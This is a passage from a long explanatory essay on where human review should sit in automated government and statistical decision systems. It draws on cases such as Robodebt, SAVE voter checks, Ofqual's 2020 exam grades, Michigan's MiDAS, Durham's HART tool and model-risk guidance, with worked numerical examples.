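1. The agency has independently verified the information.
2. It has told the person what it found and how to contest it.
3. The time for replying has run out. This is 30 days, unless the benefit programme has its own deadline.

The Act also defines verification. For income, the agency must confirm the amount, whether the person actually had access to it, and when. Confirming the dates would have ended the A$13,000 case above, because the employer's pay records would have shown no pay after the first 13 fortnights. It would also have helped the mother in the earlier example, whose tax record covered the previous year.

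Under this Act, an American agency can proceed if the person never replies, but only on information it has already verified. Robodebt, by contrast, allowed the department to use an unverified figure when the person didn't reply.

The Act has fairly broad exceptions. It doesn't cover matches for statistics or research that can't affect decisions about individuals, several kinds of tax matching, or the gathering of evidence in an existing investigation of a named person. Since 2016 it also hasn't covered matches by inspectors general (the internal watchdogs of federal agencies) or by agencies working with them on an audit or investigation. That may be the most important exception, because inspectors general spend much of their time looking for improper payments. A Data Integrity Board can waive verification when the data consist only of identities and benefit amounts from the agency that paid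 the benefits, and the board is highly confident that the data are accurate. An agency may also act before the notice period ends if waiting would threaten public health or safety.

The Act does not expressly require a human to do the verifying, so an agency might argue that comparing the match with a third database is enough. That check would be weak if the third database had copied its figures from one of the first two.

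### The order against information silos, and SAVE

In March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*. It directed agency heads to give designated officials access to all unclassified records and let agencies share and consolidate them. Agency heads had 30 days to withdraw or change internal guidance that prevented this. The order also called for data from state programmes that receive federal money.

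An executive order can't repeal an Act of Congress, so the conditions on benefit matching remain law. But agencies also pause where only guidance or habit calls for it, such as when an official in one department asks why another department wants a file. The order treats these pauses as obstacles. That view has some merit, because an agency that can't see another's records may go on paying someone who has died, or demand documents that the government already holds.

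The most closely studied example of large-scale matching since then is Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE), a system that US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) runs within the Department of Homeland Security. It originally checked whether immigrants qualified for benefits. States now use it to look for noncitizens on their voter rolls.

Election offices used to check one name at a time in SAVE and had to enter an identification number issued by the Department of Homeland Security, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute. If the first answer was "noncitizen", or the system couldn't confirm citizenship, their agreements with USCIS required them to request a manual search of other databases. This was formally a hold point, but agencies that used SAVE for benefits repeatedly skipped the equivalent step. *Immigration Status Verification for Benefits*,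 a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, counts these failures by year.

USCIS announced an overhaul of the system in May 2025, after which states could run whole voter rolls through it. The Department of Homeland Security did not publish the formal public notice of the changes, *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2025), until October. The privacy group EPIC and 15 other organisations objected that the department had made radical changes in defiance of long-established safeguards.

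The argument for speed is strong here. The Washington Times (2026) reports that SAVE has processed some 60 million voter queries since April 2025. Checking that many names one by one, at a minute each, would take about 500 years of full-time work. By March 2026 the system had flagged more than 330,000 dead people on the rolls and more than 25,000 possible noncitizens. The Institute for Responsive Government's *An Updated Federal System to Verify Voter Citizenship* (2025) says accurate data could spare voters "clunky, physical document-based citizenship checks", but also raises the problem of poor-quality data.

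Estimates of SAVE's accuracy differ widely, partly because they measure different things.

| Source | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| USCIS, in The Washington Times | Manual checks that reached the right answer | 98% in 2025, down from 99% in 2024 |
| Bipartisan Policy Center, in a study of four jurisdictions | Flagged people who were in fact citizens | 22% |
| Travis County, Texas | Flagged people whose citizenship the state had already verified | 65 of 97, or 67% |

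The figure from the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, comes from News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026). It is a share of the people flagged, and the people it counts are a far smaller share of all voters.

The first two figures can both be true. Suppose USCIS manually checks 1,000 people, of whom 70 are noncitizens, and is right 98% of the time for both groups. It correctly flags 69 of the 70 noncitizens and wrongly flags 19 of the 930 citizens, so 22% of the 88 people on the final list are citizens. As with mislabelled blood samples, false alarms make up a large share of the flags because real cases are so rare. *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice* (Friedman and Orey, 2026) cites an audit of more than two million Utah voter records that found 27 noncitizens and another 25 likely noncitizens.

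Many of the errors come from combining records that were correct when they were created. A child who arrives with a green card (permanent residence) can later become a citizen automatically through a parent, but if nobody updates the file, it still shows a green card holder. Citizens born abroad may never have obtained an official record of their citizenship. USCIS told PolitiFact that it manually checks flagged people who say they are citizens before it sends results to states. But a reviewer who searches the same incomplete records may reach the same wrong answer. The agency also told Congress that its cases had become more complex and that it had lost many experienced employees.

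Texas sent its counties lists of flagged voters. State officials directed clerks to demand proof of citizenship and remove anyone who didn't respond, according to The Texas Tribune. Its reporters found at least 87 wrongly flagged voters in 29 counties. As in Robodebt, the decision goes against anyone who doesn't respond in time, so someone who misses a letter loses their registration because of a match that nobody has confirmed with them. The Matching Act's verification rule probably doesn't help, because its wording covers federal benefits and voter registration isn't one.

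A hold at the county would take little staff time. SAVE flags roughly one name in 2,000, so even half an hour on each of the 25,000 flagged names would take about six years of one person's working time, spread over every participating state. In Travis County, a comparison with the state's own records would have cleared two-thirds of the list before anyone posted a letter. *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable* (Nissenbaum, 2026) reports that the Bipartisan Policy Center similarly found SAVE valuable as a first screen but poor as the only test of citizenship. Supporters such as Rosemary Jenks of the Immigration Accountability Project consider 98% good for a government programme, which seems fair for a first screen.

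### Selective editing

Statistics offices combine thousands of survey returns into national totals, and for a long time they tried to find and correct every error. In Britain, cleaning the data once took around 40% of the budget of business surveys, largely because staff had to contact firms again about doubtful answers. Selective editing is a cheaper method. Software scores each return by how much an error in it could change the published total, and people check only those with high scores. A simple version of the score is:

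score = weight × |reported value − expected value| ÷ estimated total

The weight is the number of firms in the population that the surveyed firm represents. The expected value might come from the firm's last return or from similar firms. Suppose an office estimating a total wage bill of about €200 million sends any return that scores above 0.1% to a person.

| Firm | Weight | Expected | Reported | Weight × difference | Score | Sent to a person? |
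|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a large manufacturer | 1 | €5,000,000 | €5,600,000 | €600,000 | 0.30% | Yes |
| B, a small shop | 200 | €10,000 | €13,000 | €600,000 | 0.30% | Yes |
| C, a specialist workshop | 1 | €12,000 | €120,000 | €108,000 | 0.054% | No |
| D, a restaurant | 50 | €20,000 | €20,400 | €20,000 | 0.01% | No |

Firm C has almost certainly typed an extra zero, and the office lets the figure through. Firm B is only €3,000 away from its expected value but represents 200 shops, so it matters as much to the total as the manufacturer does.

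The basic score treats every surprising value as equally likely to be wrong. Many offices therefore multiply it by a measure of suspicion. If A's higher wage bill has only a 10% chance of being an error, its score falls to 0.03% and nobody needs to call. In *Selective Editing Using Contamination Model* (2022), a continuous measure of suspicion made editing more efficient than one that only sorts returns into categories. Forteza and García-Uribe (2025), in *A Score Function to Prioritize Editing in Household Survey Data*, use machine learning to decide which household returns people should check first.

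Savings vary with the survey. Spanish statisticians tested the method in a simulation on surveys of industrial turnover and orders, then began using it in February 2013. In both the simulation and actual production, they recontacted firms less often and data quality stayed about the same. This is better evidence than a simulation alone, though it comes from surveys where a firm's past returns are a useful guide. When the US Census Bureau investigated selective editing for its survey of government finances, it found that some figures were very volatile from one year to the next (McKenzie, Craig and Hogue, 2007, *Investigation of Selective Editing Procedures for the Annual Survey of Government Finances*). Such volatility makes the expected value, and therefore the score, less reliable. Missing answers also need a separate rule, because a blank can't be compared with an expected value.

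Small errors can add up even when no single return reaches the threshold. Suppose 150 firms like D include a bonus that the form excludes, and each adds €20,000 to the weighted total. The software holds none of their returns, but the total is €3 million too high, five times the effect of firm A. *Probability-Sampling Approach to Editing* proposes also checking a random sample of returns. If staff checked 15 randomly chosen firms from the 150, they would find weighted errors of €300,000. Each firm had a one in ten chance of selection, so dividing by 0.1 gives an estimate of €3 million for the whole group. Benefits agencies could use the same method to estimate how many wrong matches their triggers miss.

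They couldn't use the score unchanged. Letting firm C's mistake through makes sense when the office wants a national total, but it would be terrible if C's tax bill depended on the figure. A benefit system should measure the error against the household's income, because losing €150 a month is serious for a family living on €1,400, even though the amount is trivial to the budget.

Before Robodebt, Australian officials used something close to selective editing, choosing the 20,000 files with the largest and most suspicious discrepancies. The Royal Commission thought those files had probably yielded most of the money. Under Robodebt, the department pursued the remaining discrepancies, and nobody knows how many of the debts it recovered were smaller than the cost of collecting them. A statistics office can usually accept a low-scoring return without checking it. The department could also have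 left its low-priority discrepancies alone, but it turned them into debts.

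## Holding a model or an analysis before anyone relies on it

An hour spent reviewing a model before its release probably does more good than an hour officials spend correcting bad matches one household at a time, because fixing the model helps every household the error would have affected. But the people who approve a model mostly see averages and test scores, so they can release a harmful model without looking at a single case it gets wrong.

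### Choices that apply to every later case

Statisticians and engineers usually design the model, but some of their choices are policy decisions: what the model predicts, which inputs it may use and where the threshold is set.

The benefits agency's files record repayments, penalties and officials' suspicions, but not fraud itself. If the agency trains its model to predict repayments, the model will also flag families who made honest mistakes, because they had to repay too.

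A model's inputs raise similar questions. A postcode may improve the predictions, but two families with identical finances can get different treatment because of where they live. Removing the postcode may change little if another input, such as the local office that took the claim, carries nearly the same information.

Suppose 10,000 families claim the supplement, 200 of them have made false declarations, and the agency investigates every claim that scores above a threshold. Each row below is a confusion table, which counts the families investigated and not investigated, both among those who made false declarations and among those who did not.

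| Threshold | False claims flagged | False claims missed | Honest families flagged | Honest families left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 80 | 120 | 100 | 9,700 |
| 70 | 130 | 70 | 350 | 9,450 |
| 50 | 160 | 40 | 900 | 8,900 |

Lowering the threshold from 90 to 70 catches 50 more false claims and puts 250 more honest families under investigation, or five for each extra false claim. Lowering it again, from 70 to 50, puts about 18 more honest families under investigation for each extra false claim. That second step is worth taking only if missing a false claim is at least 18 times as bad as investigating an honest family. Nobody can settle that with statistics, because it depends on what an investigation involves. A polite letter does little harm, but a family could lose its home if its payments stop for two months.

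If nobody chooses the threshold for flagging a case, the agency will probably use its software's default. Many tools flag any case with a predicted probability above 50%, which amounts to treating a wrongly flagged case and a missed one as equally bad.

Whoever approves the threshold should see the whole table, because a single accuracy figure can mislead. With the threshold at 90, the model is correct for 97.8% of claims, but a rule that never flagged anyone would be correct for 98%.

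### Releasing a model, step by step

US bank supervisors have had written guidance on approving models since 2011. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced that guidance, known as SR 11-7, with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new guidance describes most of the steps that a benefits agency would need.

Development generally begins with a clear statement of the model's purpose. That statement matters later because even a sound model can do harm when used in a way its builders never intended. A model used to choose families for a helpful phone call may be far too crude to use for stopping their payments.

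People other than the developers should then test the model. The guidance calls this "effective challenge", and the challengers need expertise, independence and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change". A validator without that influence can write a critical report but can't stop the release, so the review is a witness point rather than a hold point.

Before a model's release, validators mainly examine its design, including the assumptions and the choice of data, and compare its outputs with what actually happened. The guidance says that validation generally comes before first use, but that an urgent business need may force a bank to start using a model early. The bank should then consider controls such as limiting the model's use or watching it more closely.

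Sign-off releases the model or analysis for use. The guidance mentions approval only in passing, so each organisation has to decide who gives it. A sensible arrangement would be to give the statement of purpose, the confusion table and the validators' unresolved objections to one person who has the power to refuse approval.

The agency can then run the new model alongside the old system for a while, scoring live claims without acting on the new scores. If the two systems give different results for 400 of 10,000 claims, officials can read those files before the new model affects anybody. They should also read a few files where the results match, since both systems may be wrong.

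Finally, the approved model has to be the one that goes into service. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of how organisations put responsible AI principles into practice. Some of the systems it describes compute a digital fingerprint of the data, code, settings and finished model. Changing any of these changes the fingerprint, so an undocumented edit after approval can be detected. Other systems block a release automatically if required evidence is missing. Some require fairness tests and human approval for high-risk models but lighter checks for low-risk ones. This saves effort, but it gives a lot of power to whoever assigns the risk level.

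The bank guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The guidance doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents. According to the consultancy KPMG, the regulators planned to ask for information about these separately.

Its definition of a model also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, so Robodebt's averaging might not have counted as a model. An agency that borrows the banks' approach should decide what needs approval based on the effect on people, however simple the mathematics.

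### When an approved model changes

An approval covers one version of a model in the conditions under which people tested it. Retraining produces a new version, which needs a new release. Some companies retrain every few hours, too often for a committee to meet each time, but the committee can approve limits in advance. For example, a retrained model could go live automatically if it flags between 4% and 6% of a fixed set of test claims and catches at least as many false claims as the previous version. Otherwise, it would wait for a person to review it.

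A model can also become less reliable without changing, because the world around it changes. Engineers call this drift. One common measure, the population stability index, compares today's scores with those at the time of approval. Analysts sort the scores into bands and add up, over all the bands:

(share now − share at approval) × ln(share now ÷ share at approval)

Suppose 70% of claims had low scores at approval, 20% medium and 10% high, and the shares are now 55%, 25% and 20%. The three terms are 0.036, 0.011 and 0.069, which add up to about 0.12. By a common rule of thumb, a total above 0.1 should be investigated and a total above 0.25 is a major shift.

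The index doesn't show why the scores moved. A factory may have closed, leaving many families with unusual incomes, or someone may have broken the code that reads the form. A person has to investigate, because the closure may call for a new model and the broken code for a repair. In one study from the review, Reda and colleagues report detecting drift within 18 seconds in a system that identifies phishing, but working out what to do about it will normally take much longer.

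After an alarm, the agency could return to the previous model or send the affected claims to officials until someone releases the current model. Projects in aviation and railways have gone further by linking monitoring to renewed safety certification. But Nirujan and colleagues also describe teams that got so many unhelpful alerts that they ignored the monitoring or turned it off, much as Meta's engineers silenced their data checks.

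Checking whether the model is still right can be harder than noticing drift. In medicine, a warning may lead a doctor to prevent the event that would have shown the warning was correct. A benefits agency has a similar problem if it refuses every flagged claim without investigating further, because it won't learn which families were honest. It could investigate a random sample of claims from both sides of the threshold, without letting the score affect payment until the investigation ends.

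There is little evidence on how well all this works when people are involved. The review found fewer concrete mechanisms for human oversight than for audit and compliance, and few long-term tests in production. Everyday practice lags further behind. In one of the reviewed studies, Foalem and colleagues examined 85 open-source projects that used tools for fairness, privacy or explanation, and found that developers rarely logged the fairness results. Someone asked to approve such a model might therefore have no fairness results to review.

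### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020 the UK government cancelled school exams because of the pandemic. England's exam regulator, Ofqual, had to produce grades without them. Schools sent in a predicted grade for each student in each subject and ranked the students from strongest to weakest.

Ofqual's model gave little direct weight to the predicted grades except in small groups. For each subject, it estimated the spread of grades at a school from the school's past results, adjusted for this year's students' earlier exam results. It then assigned those grades in the order of the teachers' ranking. Suppose 20 students at a school took physics, and in previous years 10% of its physics students had received an A and none an A*, the top grade. If this year's group had similar earlier exam results, the school would get roughly two As and no A*, so the student ranked first would get an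 A even if she was good enough for an A*.

Results came out on 13 August. Nearly 40% of A-level grades, the ones English universities use for admission, were below the teachers' predictions, about 36% by one grade and 3% by two. Ofqual's *A level results 2020* (2020) counts about 718,000 entries, so this was around 280,000 grades. Four days after the results, following a public outcry, the government abandoned the algorithm and used the teachers' grades. The share of grades at A or above rose from 25.2% in 2019 to an estimated 37.7%.

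Ofqual had a serious case for adjusting the teachers' grades. Its *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains that most teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how students would do on a good day. Some schools were more optimistic than others, so students at cautious schools would have lost out. Ofqual tested several models on earlier years' data, chose the most accurate and checked that it didn't systematically harm protected groups. In 51 of the 55 A-level subjects tested, the predictions were within one grade for more than 90% of students.

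"Within one grade" was a poor measure, though. A student who needs an A to study medicine and gets a B is within one grade, and may lose her place. Ofqual also reported that 96.4% of final grades were the same as the teacher's grade or within one grade of it, which is compatible with hundreds of thousands of students' grades being lowered.

The most important policy choice came before the testing, on 31 March, when the Education Secretary, Gavin Williamson, told Ofqual to keep the spread of grades similar to previous years' as far as possible. Clarke, in *Ofqual advisor*, quotes Jo-Anne Baird, one of Ofqual's independent advisers, who called this "a political direction". The advisers could help compare statistical models but could not change the aim, which ruled out accepting the teachers' grades as they stood.

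The Royal Statistical Society complained that the advisory group had too few independent members. The Society had put forward statisticians of its own, but they did not join because Ofqual wanted them to sign a confidentiality agreement. According to Tes' *Exams crisis*, the Society believed the agreement would have barred them from commenting on the chosen model for some years. By the banks' standard, the exam model had plenty of expertise behind it but too few people who were both independent and influential.

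*Awarding grades at GCSE and A level* (2025), a response to Ofqual's 2020 consultation that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry later published, gave Ofqual a good warning that schools' results vary a lot from year to year. In GCSE English language, an exam taken at 16, the share of students reaching grade 4 in 2019 was within 2.5 percentage points of the 2018 share at only about a third of schools. No statistical method could distinguish a school that had really improved from one whose teachers had been generous.

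The same response argued that an unfairly low grade does more harm than an unfairly high one, because a student can lose a university place over a low grade, while a generous grade barely affects anyone else. This is again a question of where to set the threshold. The response recommended allowing slightly more high grades overall to reduce the number of unfairly low ones. It also proposed letting schools submit evidence when their results had changed markedly, which would have amounted to a hold on the doubtful cases.

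Ofqual relied mainly on appeals instead. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) found that people had done little to review individual results before the release, although large gaps between the model's grades and the teachers' were predictable. Tes (2021) reports that Roger Taylor, then Ofqual's chair, later admitted that the regulator had allowed some results through "knowing that they would need to be changed on appeal".

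One known problem with the algorithm was how it graded bright students at schools with poor past results. In a statement reproduced in FE News' *Mutant Algorithm Exam Fiasco*, Ofqual said this affected about 0.2% of grades, but that it couldn't tell in advance which of them needed changing. A hold would only have required knowing which grades to review. If the share was the same at A level, there were about 1,400 such grades, and 35 people could have reviewed them in a week at an hour each. Schools had submitted their predictions in early June, so there was probably time. The reviewers would have struggled to compare mock exams and coursework from different schools, and correcting 1,400 grades might not have calmed the anger over the other 280,000. But it would have spared some students a result that the regulator already expected to be wrong.

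### Fixing the method before seeing the answer

People who analyse data also make choices that affect the result, such as which records to exclude and which years to compare. Suppose an agency wants to know whether its new model has reduced fraud, when in fact it has made no difference. If an analyst tries ten independent ways of measuring the effect, each with a 5% chance of finding one that isn't there, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. This can happen without dishonesty, because people naturally keep looking for mistakes while the answer seems wrong and stop when it seems right.

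In blind analysis, particle physicists settle their method before they can see the result. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) traces its use in the field to the physicist Luis Alvarez. A group had claimed to have found free quarks, particles normally confined inside others. Alvarez noticed that the group had made several corrections to its data and chosen which experimental runs to accept. He suggested a blind analysis, and the group published no further results on free quarks.

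Analysts can hide the answer from themselves in several ways. For the discovery of the Higgs boson, physicists formally approved and fixed their selection procedures before examining the region of the data where the particle might appear, according to *A note on blind technique for new physics searches in particle physics* (2021). When measuring a quantity, analysts can have software add a secret offset to the result. If the offset is 0.37 and the true result is 1.20, they see 1.57. They can tell that a correction raised the result by 0.02, but not whether it moved the result closer to the value they expected. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) explains that researchers remove the offset only before publication.

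Adam, Adamczyk and colleagues (2019), in *Methods for a blind analysis of isobar data*, describe a more elaborate procedure for comparing collisions between ruthenium nuclei with collisions between zirconium nuclei. The physicists expected the signal to differ by only about 3%, so a few convenient choices could easily have created or hidden it. The procedure had three steps:

1. Analysts received files that mixed the two kinds of collision. They used these to check the data and tune their code, then stored the code in a repository.
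2. They received files containing one kind each, with the identity disguised. They could correct for changes in the detector between half-hour runs, but could make no unrelated changes to the code.
3. Once the final code had passed verification, they ran it unchanged on the fully labelled data.

Some staff needed to know the true identities to calibrate the detector, so they could not take part in the blind analyses. The collaboration also rehearsed the procedure on data from collisions between gold nuclei.

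Unblinding an analysis is a release, as at other hold points. *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* describes how colleagues at the BABAR experiment reviewed an analysis and asked for changes while the answer was still hidden. The analysts could look at the answer only when the wider group or an internal review committee was satisfied. *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) says that many or most analyses in the field are now blind, and that most collaborations have a formal procedure.

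Blind analysis takes longer, and everyone can still agree on a bad approach. Ofqual also chose its model before producing the 2020 grades, by testing it on old data, and then kept to it when some of the results were obviously wrong. Physicists allow for this with an unwritten rule that they change nothing after unblinding unless it would be stupid not to, for instance if every sign of dark matter had appeared at midnight on the first Saturday of the month.

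Blind analysis still leaves room for good exploratory work, because it hides very little and analysts can explore old, simulated or disguised data as much as they like. An agency could let its analysts study last year's claims freely, approve their method, and only then give them this year's results. Archambault, Beecham and colleagues (2024), in *Some risks and opportunities of automated data analysis*, point out that analysts often change direction when they see intermediate results. They may find that the data doesn't contain what they thought, or realise what else they should collect. Fully automated analysis removes these chances because the person sees only the final answer.

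### Five gates in an automated evidence review

Medical researchers write systematic reviews to find all the relevant studies on a question, judge their quality and combine their results. A traditional review takes roughly 1,100 hours. In *meta-pipe*, Lin and Yeh (2026) describe a system that uses language models and statistical software to carry out a review in ten stages. They estimate model fees of $15 to $30 for a review of five to ten studies.

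The system has five mandatory gates, where a person must:

1. define the question and decide which studies qualify
2. settle disagreements about which studies to include
3. choose the type of statistical analysis
4. judge the quality of the evidence
5. interpret the results and their implications for patients.

The paper's table of stages lists a different fifth gate, where a person reviews flagged items in the data extracted from the studies. The choice between the two versions matters because they protect against different mistakes.

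The second gate has a gap. The same language model screens each study's title and abstract twice, and people settle the disagreements. The software measures consistency with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose the model screens 1,000 abstracts twice. It accepts 40 both times, rejects 930 both times and changes its answer on 30, split evenly in both directions. Observed agreement is 97%, chance agreement is 89.6% and kappa is 0.71, above the system's minimum of 0.60. A person reviews the 30 abstracts with changed answers. If eight of the 930 rejected studies are relevant, nobody sees them, because the model made the same mistake twice. Lin and Yeh acknowledge that the test measures only the model's stability and doesn't replace two independent reviewers. Checking a random sample of the rejected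 studies would help, as it does in selective editing.

Errors can also build up from one stage to the next. If each of ten stages is right 95% of the time, and mistakes at different stages are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Lin and Yeh give this figure but think it substantially overstates the problem, because people correct some errors at the gates and many errors don't cause others. For example, a wrongly rejected study is just missing. The statistical stages also run ordinary code, which doesn't make a language model's mistakes.

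If reviewers catch half the errors at five stages and the statistical stage makes none, these corrections raise the chance of a fully correct run from 60% to about 72% (0.975⁵ × 0.95⁴), which is still not reassuring. The calculation can also mislead because it assumes that errors at different stages are independent. In the mother's benefit claim, a single mismatch of dates caused all the later mistakes, and one hold after the records were joined could have prevented them.

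The calculation also assumes that reviewers never introduce errors. Suppose a stage is right 95% of the time, and a reviewer corrects half its errors but wrongly changes 3% of its correct outputs. The stage is then right 94.65% of the time, slightly less than without the reviewer.

Lin and Yeh have not tested which of these happens in their system. They say human oversight might improve or degrade its accuracy, and they describe the gates as a way of building trust rather than a proven improvement in quality. They also cite a more automated system, otto-SR, which reproduced 12 published reviews by Cochrane, a leading producer of medical evidence reviews. Otto-SR found 96.7% of the relevant studies and extracted data with 93.1% accuracy. Lin and Yeh are preparing a similar test of their own system. To measure the gates' effect, they would need to run the same reviews with and without them,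 and count both the errors that people caught and the correct outputs that people changed.

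## Holding a decision before it takes effect

The last chance to hold a case comes after the software has produced a decision but before anyone acts on it, for example by sending a letter or stopping payments. A reviewer at this point can consider a specific person and a definite outcome, which someone approving a model can't. But the decision also reflects any mistakes made earlier in the pipeline, and the reviewer usually doesn't know about them.

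An agency would have to decide similar cases with and without a person to find out how much such a hold helps. Michigan's unemployment agency never ran that experiment, but its figures could easily be mistaken for the results of one.

### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan used software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find fraud among people claiming unemployment benefits. MiDAS settled some cases by itself and passed others to an investigator. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later re-examined the cases in which it had imposed a fraud penalty and the claimant hadn't appealed, and reported the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

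| Who made the original finding | Cases | Share later reversed | Number reversed (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

The figures can't show that the investigators roughly halved the error rate, because the state didn't assign cases to them at random. If the software sent them the cases with the strongest evidence, fewer of those cases would have failed on review even if every investigator had simply clicked "confirm". If it sent them the most confusing cases, the investigators did better than they appear to in the table.

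The table also leaves out anyone an investigator cleared, because it counts only cases that ended in a penalty. If investigators had received 1,000 cases as weak as the computer-only ones, 850 would have deserved reversal. They would have had to clear about 732 of those 850, and keep all 150 sound cases, to bring the reversal rate down to 44%. The 44% could therefore mean that investigators caught most of the bad cases, or that they caught none but started with better cases.

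According to the agency, people in most of the reversed cases had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. Treating an honest mistake as fraud is still a serious error, since the two have very different consequences. These cases also seem a good reason to involve a person, because a wage record can't show what someone intended.

The higher figure of 93% that often appears in accounts of MiDAS comes from a 2016 review. According to Michigan Public's *State review*, that review covered only some of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* gives 93% as the system's error rate for the whole period, a broader claim than the review made. The 85% figure is a better estimate for the computer-only findings because it covers every such finding that nobody appealed.

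The investigators' cases went wrong largely because of a calculation made before the cases reached them. By May 2017, the agency had re-examined 14,454 cases that had some staff involvement and reversed 6,872 of them (*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). In 72% of those reversals, the agency had originally averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter, much as Robodebt did over longer periods.

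Suppose a man earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, then loses his job and claims benefits for the other eight. Averaging his earnings over all 13 weeks makes it look as if he hid $500 in each week he claimed. An investigator who opens his file finds that his statement conflicts with what looks like a record from his employer. Unless the investigator knows that the $500 is an average, the obvious conclusion is that he lied.

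This practice accounts for about a third of the staff-involved cases the agency had re-examined by May. The US Department of Labor later disallowed it, and the agency then reversed these findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown. Employers often didn't, so some reversals reflect missing evidence rather than proof that the claimant was honest.

Other reversals better support a hold at this stage. In 15% of them, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. In another 7.5%, the relevant information had been added to the file after the original decision. An investigator who had telephoned the claimant, or waited a little longer for the post, might have got these cases right the first time.

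In August 2015, the agency stopped using software to issue fraud findings and gave the job to trained staff, who could contact the claimant or the employer.

### Deciding, confirming and hearing appeals

Suppose the benefits agency in the earlier example wants a person involved before it refuses the mother's supplement. It could ask an official to decide the claim, starting from the evidence and choosing an outcome. It could instead ask the official to confirm the refusal, starting from the software's answer and looking for a reason to reject it. Or it could send the refusal letter and let an official hear her appeal.

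An official who decides the claim has to work out which income figure is right, and may well ask the mother, but one who only confirms the automated decision can do so without considering which figure is right. An official who hears an appeal will probably get the best account of what happened, because the mother can explain it herself. But that depends on her understanding the letter and replying in time, and she has no money while she waits.

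An appeal system can miss many wrong decisions, as Michigan's did. The agency counted 4,955 fraud cases that people had settled through appeals. It later reversed about 44,000 findings against people who hadn't appealed, roughly nine for every case that went to appeal. Appeals were still useful. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or changed 41% of all the agency decisions that came before them, not only fraud findings, often because a hearing brought out facts the agency had never received.

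Appeals can also come too late to repair the damage. Carr describes claimants who lost their homes, had their wages garnished or went bankrupt. About 3,000 of them shared a $20 million settlement that a court approved in January 2024, nearly nine years after the lawsuit began.

An organisation can reduce its staff's role from making decisions to confirming them, without formally changing their jobs. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, gives an example from Poland. From 2014 to 2019, the country's employment offices used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three groups, which determined how much help they got. Advisers had the authority to change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared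 scrutiny from above.

DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a law firm's guide, points out that a reviewer who disagrees with the system may have to give more justification than one who agrees. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a written report, a busy official has a reason to agree. The simplest remedy is to ask for a short reason in both cases.

### Durham's HART tool

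The police in Durham, England, are a harder case because people disagree about who was really deciding. From 2016 the force used the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) to forecast whether people it had arrested would offend again. The model used 34 pieces of information, mostly about past offending, to rate each person as low, moderate or high risk. A moderate rating could make someone eligible for Checkpoint, a rehabilitation programme that took the place of prosecution.

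*Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018), which some of the tool's developers co-wrote, stressed that the tool only advised custody officers and would not limit their options. It said that officers often had information that the model lacked. However, Fair Trials, which campaigns against such tools, reports in *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled* that people with a high-risk forecast were not eligible for Checkpoint at all. If so, the forecast had already removed an option before the officer considered the case. The tool produced 3,292 high-risk forecasts.

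The EDPS goes further and says that officers frequently followed HART's recommendation. Its evidence is thin, mainly a statement by observers that the scores "guided decisions". Durham hasn't released figures on how many people it charged or diverted after an assessment, so nobody outside the force can check the claim.

Officers in the trial had to record their own forecast whenever they used the tool, which would make it possible to check whether they or the model effectively made the decisions. Early results showed that they agreed with the model only 55.5% of the time, so they would disagree with it in about 445 of 1,000 cases. If the final decisions followed the model in, say, 400 of those 445 cases, the model was effectively deciding, whereas a figure of 50 would mean the officers were. An agency could run this test on any scoring system, as long as officials record their view before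 they see the score.

Although the officers and the model disagreed, their overall accuracy was similar. *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* (Thompson, 2022) reports that HART's forecasts were right 53.8% of the time and the officers' 52.2%. Fair Trials compares the model's score to flipping a coin, which is too harsh because the forecast had three categories rather than two. Still, an officer who always deferred to the model would have gained very little accuracy overall. Durham eventually dropped the tool because of the work needed to keep it up to date and comply with ethical and legal requirements.

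Adding another reviewer might help, depending on what that person sees. The EDPS describes two versions of the "four-eyes principle", the rule that two people must check an important decision. In one, the second person reviews the first person's decision, so they are again confirming an existing decision. In the other, each person judges the case without knowing the other's answer. This takes about twice the work, but a disagreement shows that the case needs more thought.

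### What the law counts as human involvement

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. According to DLA Piper, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, has consistently held that human involvement must be meaningful to take a decision outside this rule. The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the outcome, so an agency cannot avoid the rule by hiring someone to press "accept" all day.

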